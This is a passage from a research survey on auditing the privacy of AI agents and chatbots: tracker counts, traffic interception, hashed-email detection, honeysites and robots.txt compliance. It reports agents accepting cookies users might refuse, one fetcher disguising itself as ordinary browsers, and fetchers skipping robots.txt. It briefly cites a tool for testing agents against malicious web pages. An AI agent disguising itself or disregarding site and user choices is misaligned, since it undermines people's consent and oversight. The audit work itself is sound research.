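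*Browser Feature Usage on the Modern Web* reports an early, reassuring comparison between its crawler and manual browsing. In 83.7% of cases, browsing a site by hand for 90 seconds triggered no browser features that the crawler had missed. The comparison did not test which companies received data.

*The Representativeness of Automated Web Crawls as a Surrogate for Human Browsing* (Zeber, Bird and colleagues, 2020) compared a crawl with the browsing of about 52,000 Firefox volunteers in July and August 2019. On popular sites, the crawler contacted a median of 11.6 third-party domains per visit, compared with 4.5 for people. For known tracking domains, the medians were 6.1 and 1.9, respectively.

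They suggest that cookie syncing explains part of the gap. Tracking companies exchange requests to match their separate identifiers for a browser, and they don't need to repeat this once the identifiers are matched. The crawler started each visit with an empty browser, so it looked like a new user every time. Firefox was also beginning to block some tracking cookies for its users during the study.

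A single visit can also understate what a person encounters over time. When the same volunteer returned to a site a day later, on average only 40% of the third-party domains seen across the two visits appeared in both.

*Beyond the Crawl* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic, 2025) shows that a crawler can miss fingerprinting that real users encounter. Fingerprinting identifies a browser from features such as its fonts and graphics hardware. The researchers paid 30 people to browse 3,000 popular sites and then sent a crawler to the same 14,895 pages. The participants encountered fingerprinting on 471 sites, and the crawler missed it on 211 of those (45%).

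In 135 of the 211 cases, the fingerprinting was on a home page that the crawler had loaded. The researchers revisited 11 of these home pages by hand. Five ran bot detection after the page loaded, four waited for the visitor to accept cookies, and two remained unexplained. Another 15 of the missed sites used fingerprinting on login or account pages.

Part of this gap arose because Annamalai and colleagues told participants to accept cookie banners, while their crawler never accepted any. A crawler that accepted them would probably have found some of the missing sites.

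The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. An empty browser inflates the number of domains contacted per visit, while a crawler that doesn't log in or accept cookies misses some of the scripts that people trigger. A crawler can therefore record too many third parties and still miss some that matter. Similar totals can also be misleading. Zeber and colleagues found fingerprinting about equally often in the crawl and the human data, but for most types of fingerprinting, only 30–40% of the domains serving the scripts were the same.

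### Agents, scripted crawlers and people on the same pages

In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) added agents to the comparison. They crawled 2,000 popular sites between July and October 2026, half from the Tranco top 10,000 and half from a ranking of sites popular with Chrome users. Four scripted crawlers followed links in a fixed order, using Chromium or Firefox, with and without measures to hide the automation.

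Two agents, Browser Use and SuperScraper, chose their own links. Browser Use works mainly from a page's text and a list of its clickable elements. The researchers built SuperScraper to work only from screenshots and to use the computer's ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, with instructions to visit ten pages per site and dismiss anything that blocked the view.

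Agents and scripts tend to visit different pages, so the researchers also sent a scripted crawler to every address the agents had visited. They counted tracker organisations, the companies behind known tracking domains. On the pages Browser Use visited, the agent recorded an average of 6.00 per page and the crawler 4.01. On the pages SuperScraper visited, the agent averaged 7.24 and the crawler 4.29.

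To find out which result was closer to human experience, the researchers asked 26 adults to use a recording extension while each browsing 15 assigned sites. The participants visited 4,353 pages on 415 sites. For pages that both people and a crawler visited, they calculated recall and precision. Recall was the share of tracker organisations encountered by participants that the crawler also recorded. Precision was the share of tracker organisations recorded by the crawler that participants also encountered.

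| | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 82–87% | 48–49% |
| Scripted crawlers | 58–68% | 65–70% |

For every 100 tracker organisations in the participants' visits, Browser Use recorded about 171, of which 82 matched and 89 did not. The agents missed fewer of the participants' tracker organisations than the scripted crawlers did, but recorded many more that did not match. A score that combines recall and precision was similar for all six crawlers, at 0.61 to 0.66.

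The researchers logged what Browser Use clicked in a separate crawl of 445 sites. The agent explicitly accepted cookies 201 times and rejected them once, and it clicked vaguer buttons such as "OK" 47 times. In the ten seconds after a confirmed consent click, scripts loaded from an average of 9.2 new third-party domains, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click that loaded a page. The instruction to dismiss overlays may have encouraged the agent to accept cookies, since that is often the quickest way to clear a banner.

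Consent can explain at most part of the agents' additional trackers. Pages with consent-management software were 28% of the pages in the comparison with the scripted crawler but accounted for 62–65% of the agents' additional trackers. On pages without such software, however, the agents still recorded about 1.6 times as many trackers as participants did.

**Visit length.** On pages that both visited, participants spent a median of about 7 seconds and Browser Use spent 27. When the researchers discarded everything the agent recorded after the matching human visit had ended, its tracker total fell from 1.71 to 0.95 times the participants' total. SuperScraper's fell from 1.76 to 1.28 times. Extra time alone doesn't add trackers, since a scripted crawler that stayed about 50% longer on each page recorded no more of them. The agents probably used some of the time for clicks that loaded more trackers.

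Sites refused 5–8% of each crawler's home-page visits. On sites where the plain Chromium crawler recorded at least six pages, its refusal rate rose from 0.2% on the home page to 10.4% on the next five pages, while the agents' rates did not rise. An audit limited to home pages would have missed this difference. Using different automation software removed most of Chromium's increase but did not increase the number of trackers recorded, so better access alone can't explain the agents' higher tracker counts.

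Comparing totals can also mislead for fingerprinting, because the agents and participants recorded it at similar rates but the methods differed. The agents recorded it on 21% of shared pages and the participants on 20–23%. Scripts queried the graphics hardware on 17–20% of the participants' pages but on no more than 0.5% of the agents', where other methods were more common.

The human sample is a weak standard for judging these crawlers. It has only 26 people, some of whom didn't finish their assigned sites, and the researchers pooled their visits without recording their consent choices. The participants also cleared their browsing data and turned off other extensions, so they looked more like new users than people with years of cookies or an ad blocker. If established users meet fewer trackers, as Zeber and colleagues' results suggest, the agents' precision against ordinary browsing would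 be even lower.

The choice of sites may also have raised SuperScraper's recall, because the participants' sites came from a group of 450 on which SuperScraper had already recorded scripts from a known tracker. The study tested one small model from US connections, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to commercial agents such as Comet or ChatGPT Agent.

### What a person would meet and what a person's agent meets

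Whether the 89 unmatched trackers are errors depends on what the auditor wants to measure. They are false positives if the auditor is using the agent to estimate what a person would encounter on a site. But they may be the main finding if the auditor is studying what happens when people send an agent in their place, because an agent that accepts cookies its user would have refused exposes the browser to more companies.

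| Choice | To estimate what a person would meet | To estimate what a person's agent meets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | A fixed policy that matches the people of interest | The agent's own choice, which the auditor records |
| Time on each page | Close to human visits | As long as the agent takes |
| Browser history | Similar to the person's | Whatever the product normally uses |
| Trackers absent from human visits | Errors to reduce | Possible effects of using an agent |

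Sakib and colleagues' results don't yet show how much extra tracking real users face from their agents, because few people would ask an agent to visit ten pages of a site and close the pop-ups. A better test would give people and agents the same errand, such as finding the cheapest pair of shoes, and compare all the companies each contacted before finishing. An agent might encounter more trackers on each page but need fewer pages, and so expose the user to fewer companies overall.

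The same number of trackers can also mean different amounts of exposure for the user, depending on where the browser runs. When a local agent uses the user's everyday browser, trackers can read the cookies they set there earlier. They may not be able to connect a cloud agent's visit to the user unless the agent logs in or types something identifying.

### Settings to fix and record

An audit often needs accounts, because without them it would leave out much of what people do with agents. In Yang and colleagues' data, Google's document tools, email and LinkedIn accounted for about a third of agent requests, and most tasks on them require a login. Each agent should have its own test accounts so that one agent's activity doesn't affect another's results, and the accounts should be filled with invented content.

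Where the product allows it, auditors should run tasks with both an empty browser profile, which is easy to reproduce, and one that has built up cookies over several weeks. Comparing the results shows how much they depend on looking like a new user.

Location affects which content, scripts and consent banners appear. Zeber and colleagues ran simultaneous crawls from a home connection in Texas and a Google cloud server and found differences, especially in the fingerprinting scripts. Sakib and colleagues note that consent banners are less common in the United States than in the EU, so consent may matter more in a European audit. A cloud agent's requests come from the server's location, so the auditor should record that location as well as the user's.

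To test how an agent handles cookie consent, an auditor can first leave the choice to the agent, then repeat the task with an instruction to reject optional cookies. The first set of runs shows the agent's default, and the second shows whether a user can change it.

A time limit can cut off the end of a task, which is often where an agent submits a form or reaches a checkout. Sakib and colleagues allowed ten minutes per site in their consent-logging crawl, and 68% of visits ended before the agent had finished. Pilot runs can show how long a task usually takes. The log should state whether each run finished, failed, ended in a refusal or ran out of time, because a run that stopped early is poor evidence that the agent would have sent no data later in the task.

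Auditors need to take the same care with versions. Wang and colleagues fixed Browser Use at version 0.9.2, while Sakib and colleagues used 0.13.4, so two studies from the same year tested different software under the same name. Auditors usually can't fix the version of a commercial agent, but they can record the date and time, the account and subscription, and any model or browser version the product displays.

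The web changes during an audit as well. After three weeks, only 25% of the fingerprinting script addresses in Zeber and colleagues' crawls were still the same. If an auditor tests one agent in March and another in April, some of the difference between them may come from the sites. Alternating between agents avoids this problem. Auditors can also run a scripted crawler on the same pages every week. A change in the agent's results probably comes from the sites if the crawler's results change too, and from the agent if they don't.

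## Recording an agent's traffic from the user's side

Once the agents, tasks and settings are fixed, an auditor can start recording the data that leaves the user's device. The auditor sets up a test account with recognisable details, captures and decodes the requests, searches them for those details, and works out who owns each domain that received any.

### Capturing readable requests

The simplest capture starts with a new account and an empty browser profile, so that old cookies and conversations can't affect the result. The account's name and email address should be seeded identifiers, which are unique values planted to show where data goes. Recording should begin before sign-up, because trackers can read an email address before the user submits the form. Recording some idle time also helps to separate background traffic from traffic the user triggers. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy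 Audits* (2026) left each Android app idle for two minutes and then simulated three minutes of use.

If the user controls the agent from a web page, the browser's developer tools are usually enough, because they log each request before the browser encrypts it. But an agent may also send requests from outside the browser. *IPI-proxy* (2026) describes a tool for testing agents against malicious web pages. It explains that a browser extension would miss requests sent from outside the browser, while a network proxy can record an agent that switches between an automated browser, its own web client and an MCP tool.

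A proxy relays traffic between the device and the internet. It normally can't read that traffic, because TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, makes each server prove its identity with a certificate from an authority that the device trusts. Researchers get around this by adding their own authority to the test device. In the setup that *mopri* (Ziepel et al., 2026) describes for mobile apps, the proxy then presents its own certificate, decrypts and records the request, and forwards it to the real server. Vekaria and colleagues also relied on readable traffic to audit AI browser assistants.

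An auditor can read some coding agents' model requests without decrypting traffic, because the user can choose where the agents send them. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) pointed five coding agents at a server they controlled and gave every release the same short prompt. They captured the first request to the main model from 1,886 of 1,911 releases. In one Claude Code request, the user's sentence made up 0.03% of the content. Most of the rest was instructions and tool definitions, but the request also included the working directory and the machine's kernel version.

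This shortcut captures only model requests. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists other data that can leave the machine, including usage metrics, error reports and conversations submitted as feedback. Users can turn these off, but turning off the metrics also stops the agent from checking which features to enable, and some features may stop working. Auditors who disable metrics are therefore testing a slightly different product.

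### When certificate pinning blocks the proxy

Some apps use certificate pinning, which means they accept only a certificate or key that the developer has built into the app. Pinning protects users from anyone who has tricked or compromised a certificate authority, but it also makes the app reject the researcher's proxy. Pradeep, Paracha and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of Certificate Pinning in Android & iOS*, note that pinning can hide an app's data collection from users and auditors. Pinning matters most for agents that run as mobile or desktop apps, since a browser's developer tools can read web requests before they are encrypted.

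Researchers can remove the check by modifying the app, or intercept the function that performs it while the app runs. Both methods can fail. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of mental health apps, captured traffic from 20 apps but could decrypt it for only 8. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) reports that 3 of 16 apps would not run in the test environment and another 7 crashed frequently.

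Auditors should report an app as unknown if they couldn't decrypt its traffic. Suppose four of the eight decrypted mental health apps had sent a user's message to an advertising company. That would be 50% of the decrypted apps, but the share of all 20 could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on the other 12.

Pinning can also hide an app's traffic to one destination while leaving the rest readable. In *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025), a study of parental control apps, connections to two Google services, Crashlytics and Firebase Analytics, often failed because of pinning, so the researchers couldn't tell what personal information those connections carried. An auditor who dropped the failed connections from the log would undercount the recipients the audit was meant to find.

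### What a cloud-hosted agent leaves to capture

A cloud browser's requests to websites never pass through the user's device, so decrypting the traffic there doesn't reveal them. Three of the eight agents that Ukani and colleagues tested worked this way: ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner and Browserbase's Director. Traffic recorded on the user's side would contain little more than the instruction, any progress the provider displayed, the final answer and requests to any trackers on the page where the user typed the instruction.

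Director produces code that repeats the agent's actions on the user's own machine, so an auditor could capture the traffic from a replay. The replay would show which trackers the pages the agent visited load in a local browser, but the sites might treat the agent's cloud browser differently.

### Finding a hashed email address

Scripts often compress or encode data before sending it, so the auditor has to decompress or decode it before searching. Scripts also tend to send email addresses as hashes. A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length, which is 64 hexadecimal digits for SHA-256. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a single letter gives a different one. Scripts therefore often normalise an address before hashing it, for example by removing stray spaces and converting capitals to lower case.

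The following example uses an invented request to an advertising domain.

| Step | Value |
| --- | --- |
| The auditor types an address into the sign-up form | Test@Example.com |
| The advertising script normalises it | test@example.com |
| The script applies SHA-256 | 973dfe46… (64 digits in full) |
| The auditor finds the code in a request to the advertising domain | em=973dfe46… |

The auditor can hash the test address in advance, both as typed and in lower case, and search every request for either result, so there is no need to reverse the hash. Repeating the run with a second address is a good check, because the hash in the request should change to match the new address.

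The advertising company can use the same method. *I Know What You Bought Last Summer* (2025) points out that a company that already has a person's email address can hash it and match the result to the code it receives. Hashing therefore hides the address only from recipients that don't already know it and can't guess it.

A real audit needs an email address that nobody else uses. In *Leaky Forms*, Senol, Acar and colleagues added each website's domain after a plus sign in the address, so that any later email revealed which site had collected it. In 2021, they typed these addresses into forms on the 100,000 most popular websites without submitting the forms. In the crawl from the EU, trackers received the address or its hash from 1,844 sites. A separate mailbox for each site would be safer, because a script could delete everything after the plus sign before hashing the address.

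Data can pass through several layers of encoding, such as a hash followed by Base64, which represents data using letters, digits and a few symbols. Senol and colleagues searched through up to three layers. The number of combinations grows quickly with each layer. With 20 possible encodings and hashes, one address has 20 + 20² + 20³ = 8,420 possible forms.

### How a search misses data that is there

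Even a familiar encoding can cause a false negative, where the search misses data the request contains. Base64 converts three bytes at a time, so the encoded form of an address depends on where the address falls in the message. Encoded on its own, test@example.com starts with dGVzdEBl, but with a quotation mark in front, the encoded string starts with InRlc3RA. A search for the first string would miss the second, so it is better to decode the whole message and then look for the address.

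Unfamiliar encodings are harder to detect. Senol and colleagues found three that their original search had missed: a cipher that swapped each letter for another, a compression format called lzstring, and a hash with a fixed salt, which is text that the script adds to the address before hashing. They noticed because companies that didn't appear in their results were sending email to the test addresses. They then read those companies' scripts and added the missing encodings to the search.

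A salt written into the script defeats the search only until the auditor finds the salt. Encryption can be harder to overcome, because if a script encrypts the address with a new random key each time, no list of known values will match the output. The proxy removes only the TLS layer, so the message it records is still unreadable.

One solution is to observe the data before the script encodes it. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) used VisibleV8, a modified version of Chromium that logs what each script reads from a page and what it sends. If a script reads the email field and then sends an unreadable message, the auditor at least knows which script to investigate. This doesn't prove that the message contains the email address, since the script may have read the field for another reason.

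Searches also produce false positives. An auditor who uses the prompt "pregnancy test near me" might search for "test", but that word is common in web code, for example in the names of A/B tests. A human needs to read the text around any match on a short or common word.

These searches all require the auditor to know the value in advance. *ReCon* (2015), a system for finding personal data in mobile traffic, used machine learning to recognise users' data without being given their details. This method is useful for real users' traffic, but it still needs readable text. In a test account the auditor chooses the values, so exact matching is simpler and its results are easier to check.

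### Working out who owns a domain

Once a search finds a match, the auditor has to identify the recipient. Auditors usually start by reducing each address to its registrable domain, so that copilot.microsoft.com becomes microsoft.com, and comparing it with the domain the user visited. Because one company can own several domains, they also use ownership lists such as DuckDuckGo's Tracker Radar. Bekos and colleagues compared their own assignments with Tracker Radar and another list, Disconnect. They found that 88.9% of the assignments agreed with both lists and 97.2% agreed with at least one.

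A provider's less obvious domains can still be misclassified. *AVP-Inspect* (2026), a study of Apple Vision Pro apps, treated every domain it couldn't tie to the developer as a third party. The paper acknowledges that this rule misclassifies a developer's own server if it sits on a separately registered domain. If a small agent company's servers have an unfamiliar name, the same rule could make an ordinary login look like a leak.

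Lists of known trackers are also incomplete. Senol and colleagues found 41 tracker domains that were on none of their four blocklists, and counting these raised the number of EU sites with email leaks by 13.4%. On 565 of the 1,844 sites in the EU crawl, a tracker received an email address through a request that none of its own scripts had started. An auditor should therefore record which script started each request as well as who received the data.

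### Tracking on 20 chatbot websites

In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to the websites of 20 popular AI chatbots. They created a new account on each and submitted one prompt, "pregnancy test near me", which combines a health question with an implied request for the user's location. They used Chrome because it didn't block trackers by default, and recorded traffic from when the page started loading until the chatbot finished answering. They repeated the test in a private or temporary chat on the seven chatbots that offered one.

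| | Normal chats (20 chatbots) | Private chats (7 chatbots) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots that contacted third parties | 17 | 5 |
| Companies contacted | 47 | 3 |
| Pairs of a chatbot and a third-party domain | 178 | 13 |
| Chatbots that exposed chat addresses or identifiers | 15 | 0 |
| Chatbots that sent conversation text to a session-replay service | 3 | 0 |

Session-replay services record a visit so the site's owner can watch it later. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn used one called Microsoft Clarity. Because the conversation is part of the page, Clarity received the prompt and readable parts of the answer, along with the user's name and email address.

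Most of the other exposures came from ordinary analytics and advertising tags that report the address of the current page, and each conversation has its own address. SeaArt sent chat identifiers to 12 destinations. Page titles revealed more, since some chatbots put the prompt or a keyword from it in the title. Kimi's title reached Google's advertising services, and Claude's reached Intercom, which supplies the customer-support widget on its site. On Claude and Mistral, the Intercom widget also sent Intercom the user's name and email address when the chat page loaded, even if the user never opened the widget. SeaArt sent TikTok a hashed email address, much as in the worked example.

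Private chats sent no identifying details or conversation content to third parties, but the table exaggerates the improvement because the normal and private totals cover different sets of chatbots. None of the three chatbots that sent conversation text to Clarity had a private mode. Of the seven that had one, six contacted third parties in normal chats and five did in private chats. The researchers also started recording private sessions only when private mode began, to exclude traffic from the normal page. This could also have excluded requests sent when the page loads, such as Intercom's, so the later start may explain part of the drop in identifying data.

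An audit that sends only one prompt can miss trackers that respond to later actions. Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbot platforms in May 2026 with two prompts each, then switched between the two conversations. Of these platforms, 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and 9 sent complete prompts. In follow-up runs on nine of the platforms, six exposed the title or prompt as soon as the user submitted the prompt, and all nine did when the user opened an earlier conversation. A title often appears only after the first answer, so some tags don't send it until the next page view.

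The two studies disagree about ChatOn and Manus. Jazlan and colleagues found that prompt text or keywords went to third parties on both sites after one prompt. Bekos and colleagues found that neither site exposed a title or prompt until the user opened another conversation. The sites may have changed between the tests. The studies also used different matching rules. In the follow-up runs, Bekos and colleagues looked for the whole prompt or title as plain or URL-encoded text, so they could have missed keywords and compressed data.

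Both studies cover chatbot websites, and neither shows what an agent does when it carries out a task. An auditor can use the same capture and matching procedure on agents. Some of the same trackers may also appear, because providers such as OpenAI and Manus let users run agents from the same kind of web page, where the title of a task could leak as the title of a chat does. The percentages don't apply to the sites an agent opens, the forms it fills in or the tools it calls, so an auditor has to measure those separately.

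### Analytics on the provider's own domain

In Jazlan and colleagues' tests, Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no third parties. Gemini did send page titles to Google Analytics, but the researchers didn't count it as a third party because Google owns both services. A third-party count covers only the other companies that the browser contacts directly, so a company with its own analytics business can score zero while collecting a lot of data.

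Analytics traffic can also be hard to spot when it goes to the agent's own domain. Microsoft Copilot uses Clarity, Microsoft's session-replay tool, but sends the data to an address on copilot.microsoft.com. The researchers found message identifiers and the order of messages in this traffic, but no readable conversation text. Since Microsoft owns both services, it is reasonable to leave this traffic out of a third-party count. But an auditor who looked only for Clarity's usual domain would wrongly conclude that Copilot had no session replay.

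ChatGPT sent requests to an address on chatgpt.com, and those requests contained fields associated with Datadog, a monitoring tool, and Statsig, an experimentation tool. An observer on the user's side cannot tell whether OpenAI forwards this data to another company or processes it on its own servers.

Counts of third-party domains can be misleading over time if a provider starts forwarding data through its own domain. Suppose a provider sends data directly to five analytics companies in March, then in April sends it all to a single address on its own domain, which forwards it to the same five. The number of third-party domains in the recorded traffic falls from five to zero, although the same companies still receive the data.

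Searching for the test email address doesn't solve the problem, because the provider needs the address to run the account, so it is expected in traffic to the provider's domain. Auditors can instead look for the characteristic paths and field names of known analytics tools, as Jazlan and colleagues did. They should also record which servers the provider's subdomains point to, since some of those servers may belong to other companies. Auditors should report these findings separately from the count of third-party domains, because a recognisable field suggests which tool a site uses but doesn't show who receives the data.

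### Contact, receipt and use

Different kinds of evidence support different claims about a company that appears in the traffic.

| Evidence | What it supports |
| --- | --- |
| The site's security policy permits a domain | The browser may contact it |
| The browser sends the domain a request | Its owner can see the user's network address |
| The request contains a seeded identifier | The owner received that piece of data |
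| An email address and a conversation reach the same owner with a shared identifier | The owner could connect them |
| Marketing arrives at an address used only for the test | Somebody used the address |

A domain's presence in a site's security policy is weak evidence that the site contacts it. You.com's policy listed 66 third-party domains, but Bekos and colleagues recorded an average of 13 tracker domains per session across 25 general-purpose chatbots. Thirteen of the 25 chatbots sent a conversation title or prompt to a tracker, and 11 of those 13 also sent the user's email address. On eight platforms, a single company received both, and on six of those eight, the two arrived in the same request or with a shared identifier. Those companies could have connected a named person to a conversation, but the traffic can't show whether any of them did.

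IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity contained trackers that could expose data about users' conversations. In *LeakyLM*, a critic writing as ndurner replied that a tracker that receives a conversation's web address can access its text only if the page is public, which, on the researchers' evidence, was the case for Grok and some Perplexity settings. The criticism is fair, and an auditor can test whether a page is public by opening its address in a browser that isn't logged in. Even if the page is private, a tracker can use its address to link separate events to the same conversation.

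A company can also receive data without using it. When Senol and colleagues crawled websites from the EU, the tracking company TowerData answered requests with an error code meaning "Unavailable For Legal Reasons". The requests had reached TowerData's server, but the company apparently declined to provide its service.

Evidence of how recipients later use the data usually has to come from outside the traffic capture. In *Every Keystroke You Make*, Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025) tested a sample of 15,000 websites. They found third-party scripts set up to intercept keystrokes on 38.52% of the sites, and confirmed that a script sent the intercepted text to a third party on at least 3.18%. They also found that companies used some of the intercepted email addresses for marketing, even when nobody had submitted the form.

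Auditors can run the same check on agents by giving each test account its own mailbox and watching it for several months. A message from a company that never appeared in the traffic would suggest somebody had passed the address on. An empty mailbox would be much weaker evidence that nobody had, because a company can use an address to match profiles without writing to it.

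## Observing agents on websites the researcher controls

A honeysite records visits from cloud browsers, which don't appear in traffic captured on the user's device. The researcher can also change one thing on a page and see whether the agent behaves differently.

### Building a honeysite

The basic test compares a changed page with a control page. In the shoe errand, Ukani and colleagues used the sneaker page as the control and changed only the dress-shoe page, for example by adding a consent banner or hiding the price until the visitor filled in a form. If an agent gets the sneaker price but not the dress-shoe price, the change is the likely reason. If it gets neither, it probably can't do the task at all.

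The server should log every request, even if scripts on the page also record clicks and keystrokes. Some agents never run a page's scripts, so a honeysite that relied on scripts alone would miss their visits.

The researcher also needs evidence that the agent read the live page and not an old copy. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six web agents to honeysites on a randomly named domain, which kept people from finding them by accident. The pages had a clock and an identifier that the server generated afresh. A visit counted as successful only if the agent submitted a form containing the identifier and returned the cookie the site had set at the start.

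Some agents answer questions rather than fill in forms, so the evidence has to come from their answers. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) studied AI search agents, which fetch web pages to answer a user's question. Between September and November 2026, they tested the search services that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google sell to developers, and the consumer apps of ten services. They ran each experiment on two sites with the same content, one behind the delivery network Cloudflare and one connected directly to the internet, to check that Cloudflare wasn't causing the results.

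Each test page contained codes that nobody could guess, and the question asked for one of them. The code changed whenever the researchers changed the page. The researchers could distinguish several cases by comparing the server log with the answer.

| New request in the log | Code in the answer | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Current | The service fetched the page and used it |
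| Yes | Out of date | It fetched the new page but answered from an old copy |
| Yes | None | It fetched the page but didn't use that part |
| No | Correct for some version | It answered from a stored copy |
| No | None | It never tried, or it remembered an earlier failure |

### Attributing visits to an agent

Software that requests a web page usually names itself in a line called the User-Agent header, but it can put any name there. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) cites Cloudflare's observation that Perplexity got around robots.txt by giving the name of an ordinary browser.

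A unique address for each agent is a more reliable tag, and Wang and colleagues used this method on their honeysite. Their server returned an error for any other address, which kept stray crawlers and people out of the data.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, requests from OpenAI and Anthropic carried recognisable names, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User. xAI's requests carried the names of Safari and Chrome on a Mac, and came from 7,774 network addresses spread over about 1,260 networks. A researcher who sorted the log by name would have found no visits from xAI and might have counted thousands of its visits as human. The tags also showed that xAI sent a median of six requests per question, while OpenAI and Anthropic sent one, so the number of requests is a poor measure of the number of questions.

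Researchers who add a tag to a web address should check that it is still there when the agent's service fetches the page. Anthropic's service removed some marketing parameters, including Facebook's fbclid, from addresses before fetching them, so a tag placed in one of those parameters would have been lost. A random value in a custom parameter worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

Tags work only for agents that the researcher sends. For other visitors, the server log records little more than a name and a network address. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, used those two details to look for impostors in 40 days of traffic to 36 websites run by their institution. They grouped requests by declared name and looked up the network each came from. If one network supplied at least 90% of the requests under a name, they treated requests from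 any other network as possible impostors. For example, 99.76% of requests from GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, came from a Microsoft network, so the few from other networks were suspicious.

This heuristic flagged 18 bots, most of them for only a handful of suspect requests. Baiduspider, a Chinese search crawler, had the most, with 381 of the 15,132 requests made in its name. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove these were impostors, and at least one flag looks wrong. Most AhrefsBot requests came from a hosting company, so the heuristic flagged requests from a network whose name suggests it belongs to Ahrefs itself. The heuristic would also miss an impostor who rented a server on the real bot's main network, and it can't be applied to a fetcher like xAI's, which has no main network.

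### Testing whether agents follow robots.txt

Kim and colleagues also tested whether bots obey robots.txt by changing the file on one busy site every two weeks. They started with the site's usual rules, then asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, then allowed most bots into only one section, and finally banned most bots from every page. Average compliance was 62% with the delay, 31% with the one-section rule and 26% with the full ban.

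The delay figure needs to be compared with earlier behaviour, because many bots already waited 30 seconds between requests under the usual rules. The scoring also counted an address that made only one request as compliant, so a fetcher that changed its address for nearly every request, as xAI's did in 2026, would score close to 100% however fast it sent them.

Under the full ban, the score was the share of a bot's requests that were for robots.txt. ChatGPT-User scored 100% in early 2025, meaning it requested only that file and no other pages. In late 2026, Chen and colleagues saw no requests for robots.txt from ChatGPT-User. OpenAI's policy appears to have changed in between. Kim and colleagues list ChatGPT-User among the bots whose operators had promised to respect the file, but by October 2026 OpenAI stated in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to it, because a person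 initiates its visits.

Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. Chen and colleagues found no robots.txt requests that they could attribute to xAI. Of the ten consumer apps, one clearly requested robots.txt before the page and five did not. Two cases were unclear, and two apps never fetched the page.

From this, Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. However, both of their sites allowed every crawler to fetch every page, so no fetch in the study broke a rule. The conclusion is reasonable for OpenAI, because a fetcher can't follow a file it hasn't requested (unless it gets a copy some other way) and because OpenAI's own statement supports it. The evidence about xAI is weaker. Because robots.txt is always at the same address, the researchers couldn't tag requests for it, and if xAI's fetcher had requested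 it under a browser's name, they couldn't have told that request from any other visitor's. The log shows that Anthropic's fetcher reads the rules, but not whether it obeys them. A better test would put two tagged pages on one site, ban agents from one of them in robots.txt and ask each agent about both.

Companies disagree about whether robots.txt should apply to these visits. The standard gives rules for crawlers, which it describes as automated clients, and doesn't mention fetches that a user requests. OpenAI's position is similar to the practice of ordinary browsers, which don't check robots.txt when someone clicks a link. Anthropic says its bots respect the file, and makes no exception for user-requested fetches. xAI's documentation doesn't address the question.

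Comparing an agent to a browser is most convincing when the user names the page. The comparison is weaker when the agent chooses the pages, and weaker still if the company keeps a copy to answer other people's questions, as OpenAI does, because the fetch then partly serves the same purpose as a crawl.

An audit can report separately whether an agent checked the file, whether it obeyed a ban and whether it kept to its provider's stated policy, but it can't settle which view is right. In these tests, ChatGPT-User didn't check the file, which is consistent with OpenAI's stated policy.

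### Pages that agents fetch but only partly read

The server log shows that an agent requested a page, but not whether the page's content reached the answer. To measure how much of the content did, Chen and colleagues placed five codes at different depths in long pages. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems returned every code from pages of up to 2 megabytes. xAI's returned only those in the first half megabyte, although the server had sent it the whole page.

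File type also mattered. OpenAI's fetcher downloaded all eight types in the test but reported four of them as unsupported, including Markdown and Word documents. When the researchers served the same file under five type labels, OpenAI's service accepted it under two and rejected it under three, so the label alone determined the result.

None of the three services returned codes that a script added to the page, or codes written as plain text inside a script block. A shop that loads its prices with a script could therefore log a visit from a search agent that never received the prices. To test how an agent handles a piece of text, an auditor should put the text in the page's ordinary HTML, unless the test is about scripts.

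These comparisons exclude Google because its tool gave unusable results on the researchers' sites. With one model, the tool downloaded the whole page but still reported an error.

### One user's fetch, another user's answer

To test whether services share pages between users, Chen and colleagues used one account to ask for a code on a page, then used another account to ask for a different code on the same page. The second code wasn't in the first answer, so if the service replied correctly without requesting the page again, it had kept the page itself rather than just the first answer.

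OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI shared pages between accounts in every completed trial of their developer services. Of the eight consumer apps in this test, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's app shared the page every time, and Grok did in two of three runs. Gemini reused the page only for the same user. DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched it again.

Sharing public pages reduces traffic for everyone, but sharing a page with private content would be a serious problem. The researchers tested for this with links that showed different content to each account, and found no leaks. The result is reassuring only for links of that kind, because they didn't test pages that depend on a login cookie or repeat the check in the consumer apps.

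Stored copies could also be out of date. After the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's answers began to reflect the change after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI could give the old version for a day or more. Even when OpenAI fetched the new page, about 60% of its answers to follow-up questions still used the old one. A website can send a Cache-Control header to limit how long others reuse its pages, but the services largely ignored it. The one exception was Anthropic, which on 17 October, during the study, stopped reusing the researchers' pages if they carried the instruction "no-store".

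Services cache pages, so a second run that uses the same address may leave no trace in the log, which can easily mislead an auditor into thinking the agent never visited. A brief server failure can have the same effect, because services also cache errors. Anthropic's service still treated repaired pages as broken up to about 11 hours later. Every run therefore needs a new address, and an auditor can't tell from a site's log how many people received an answer based on its pages.

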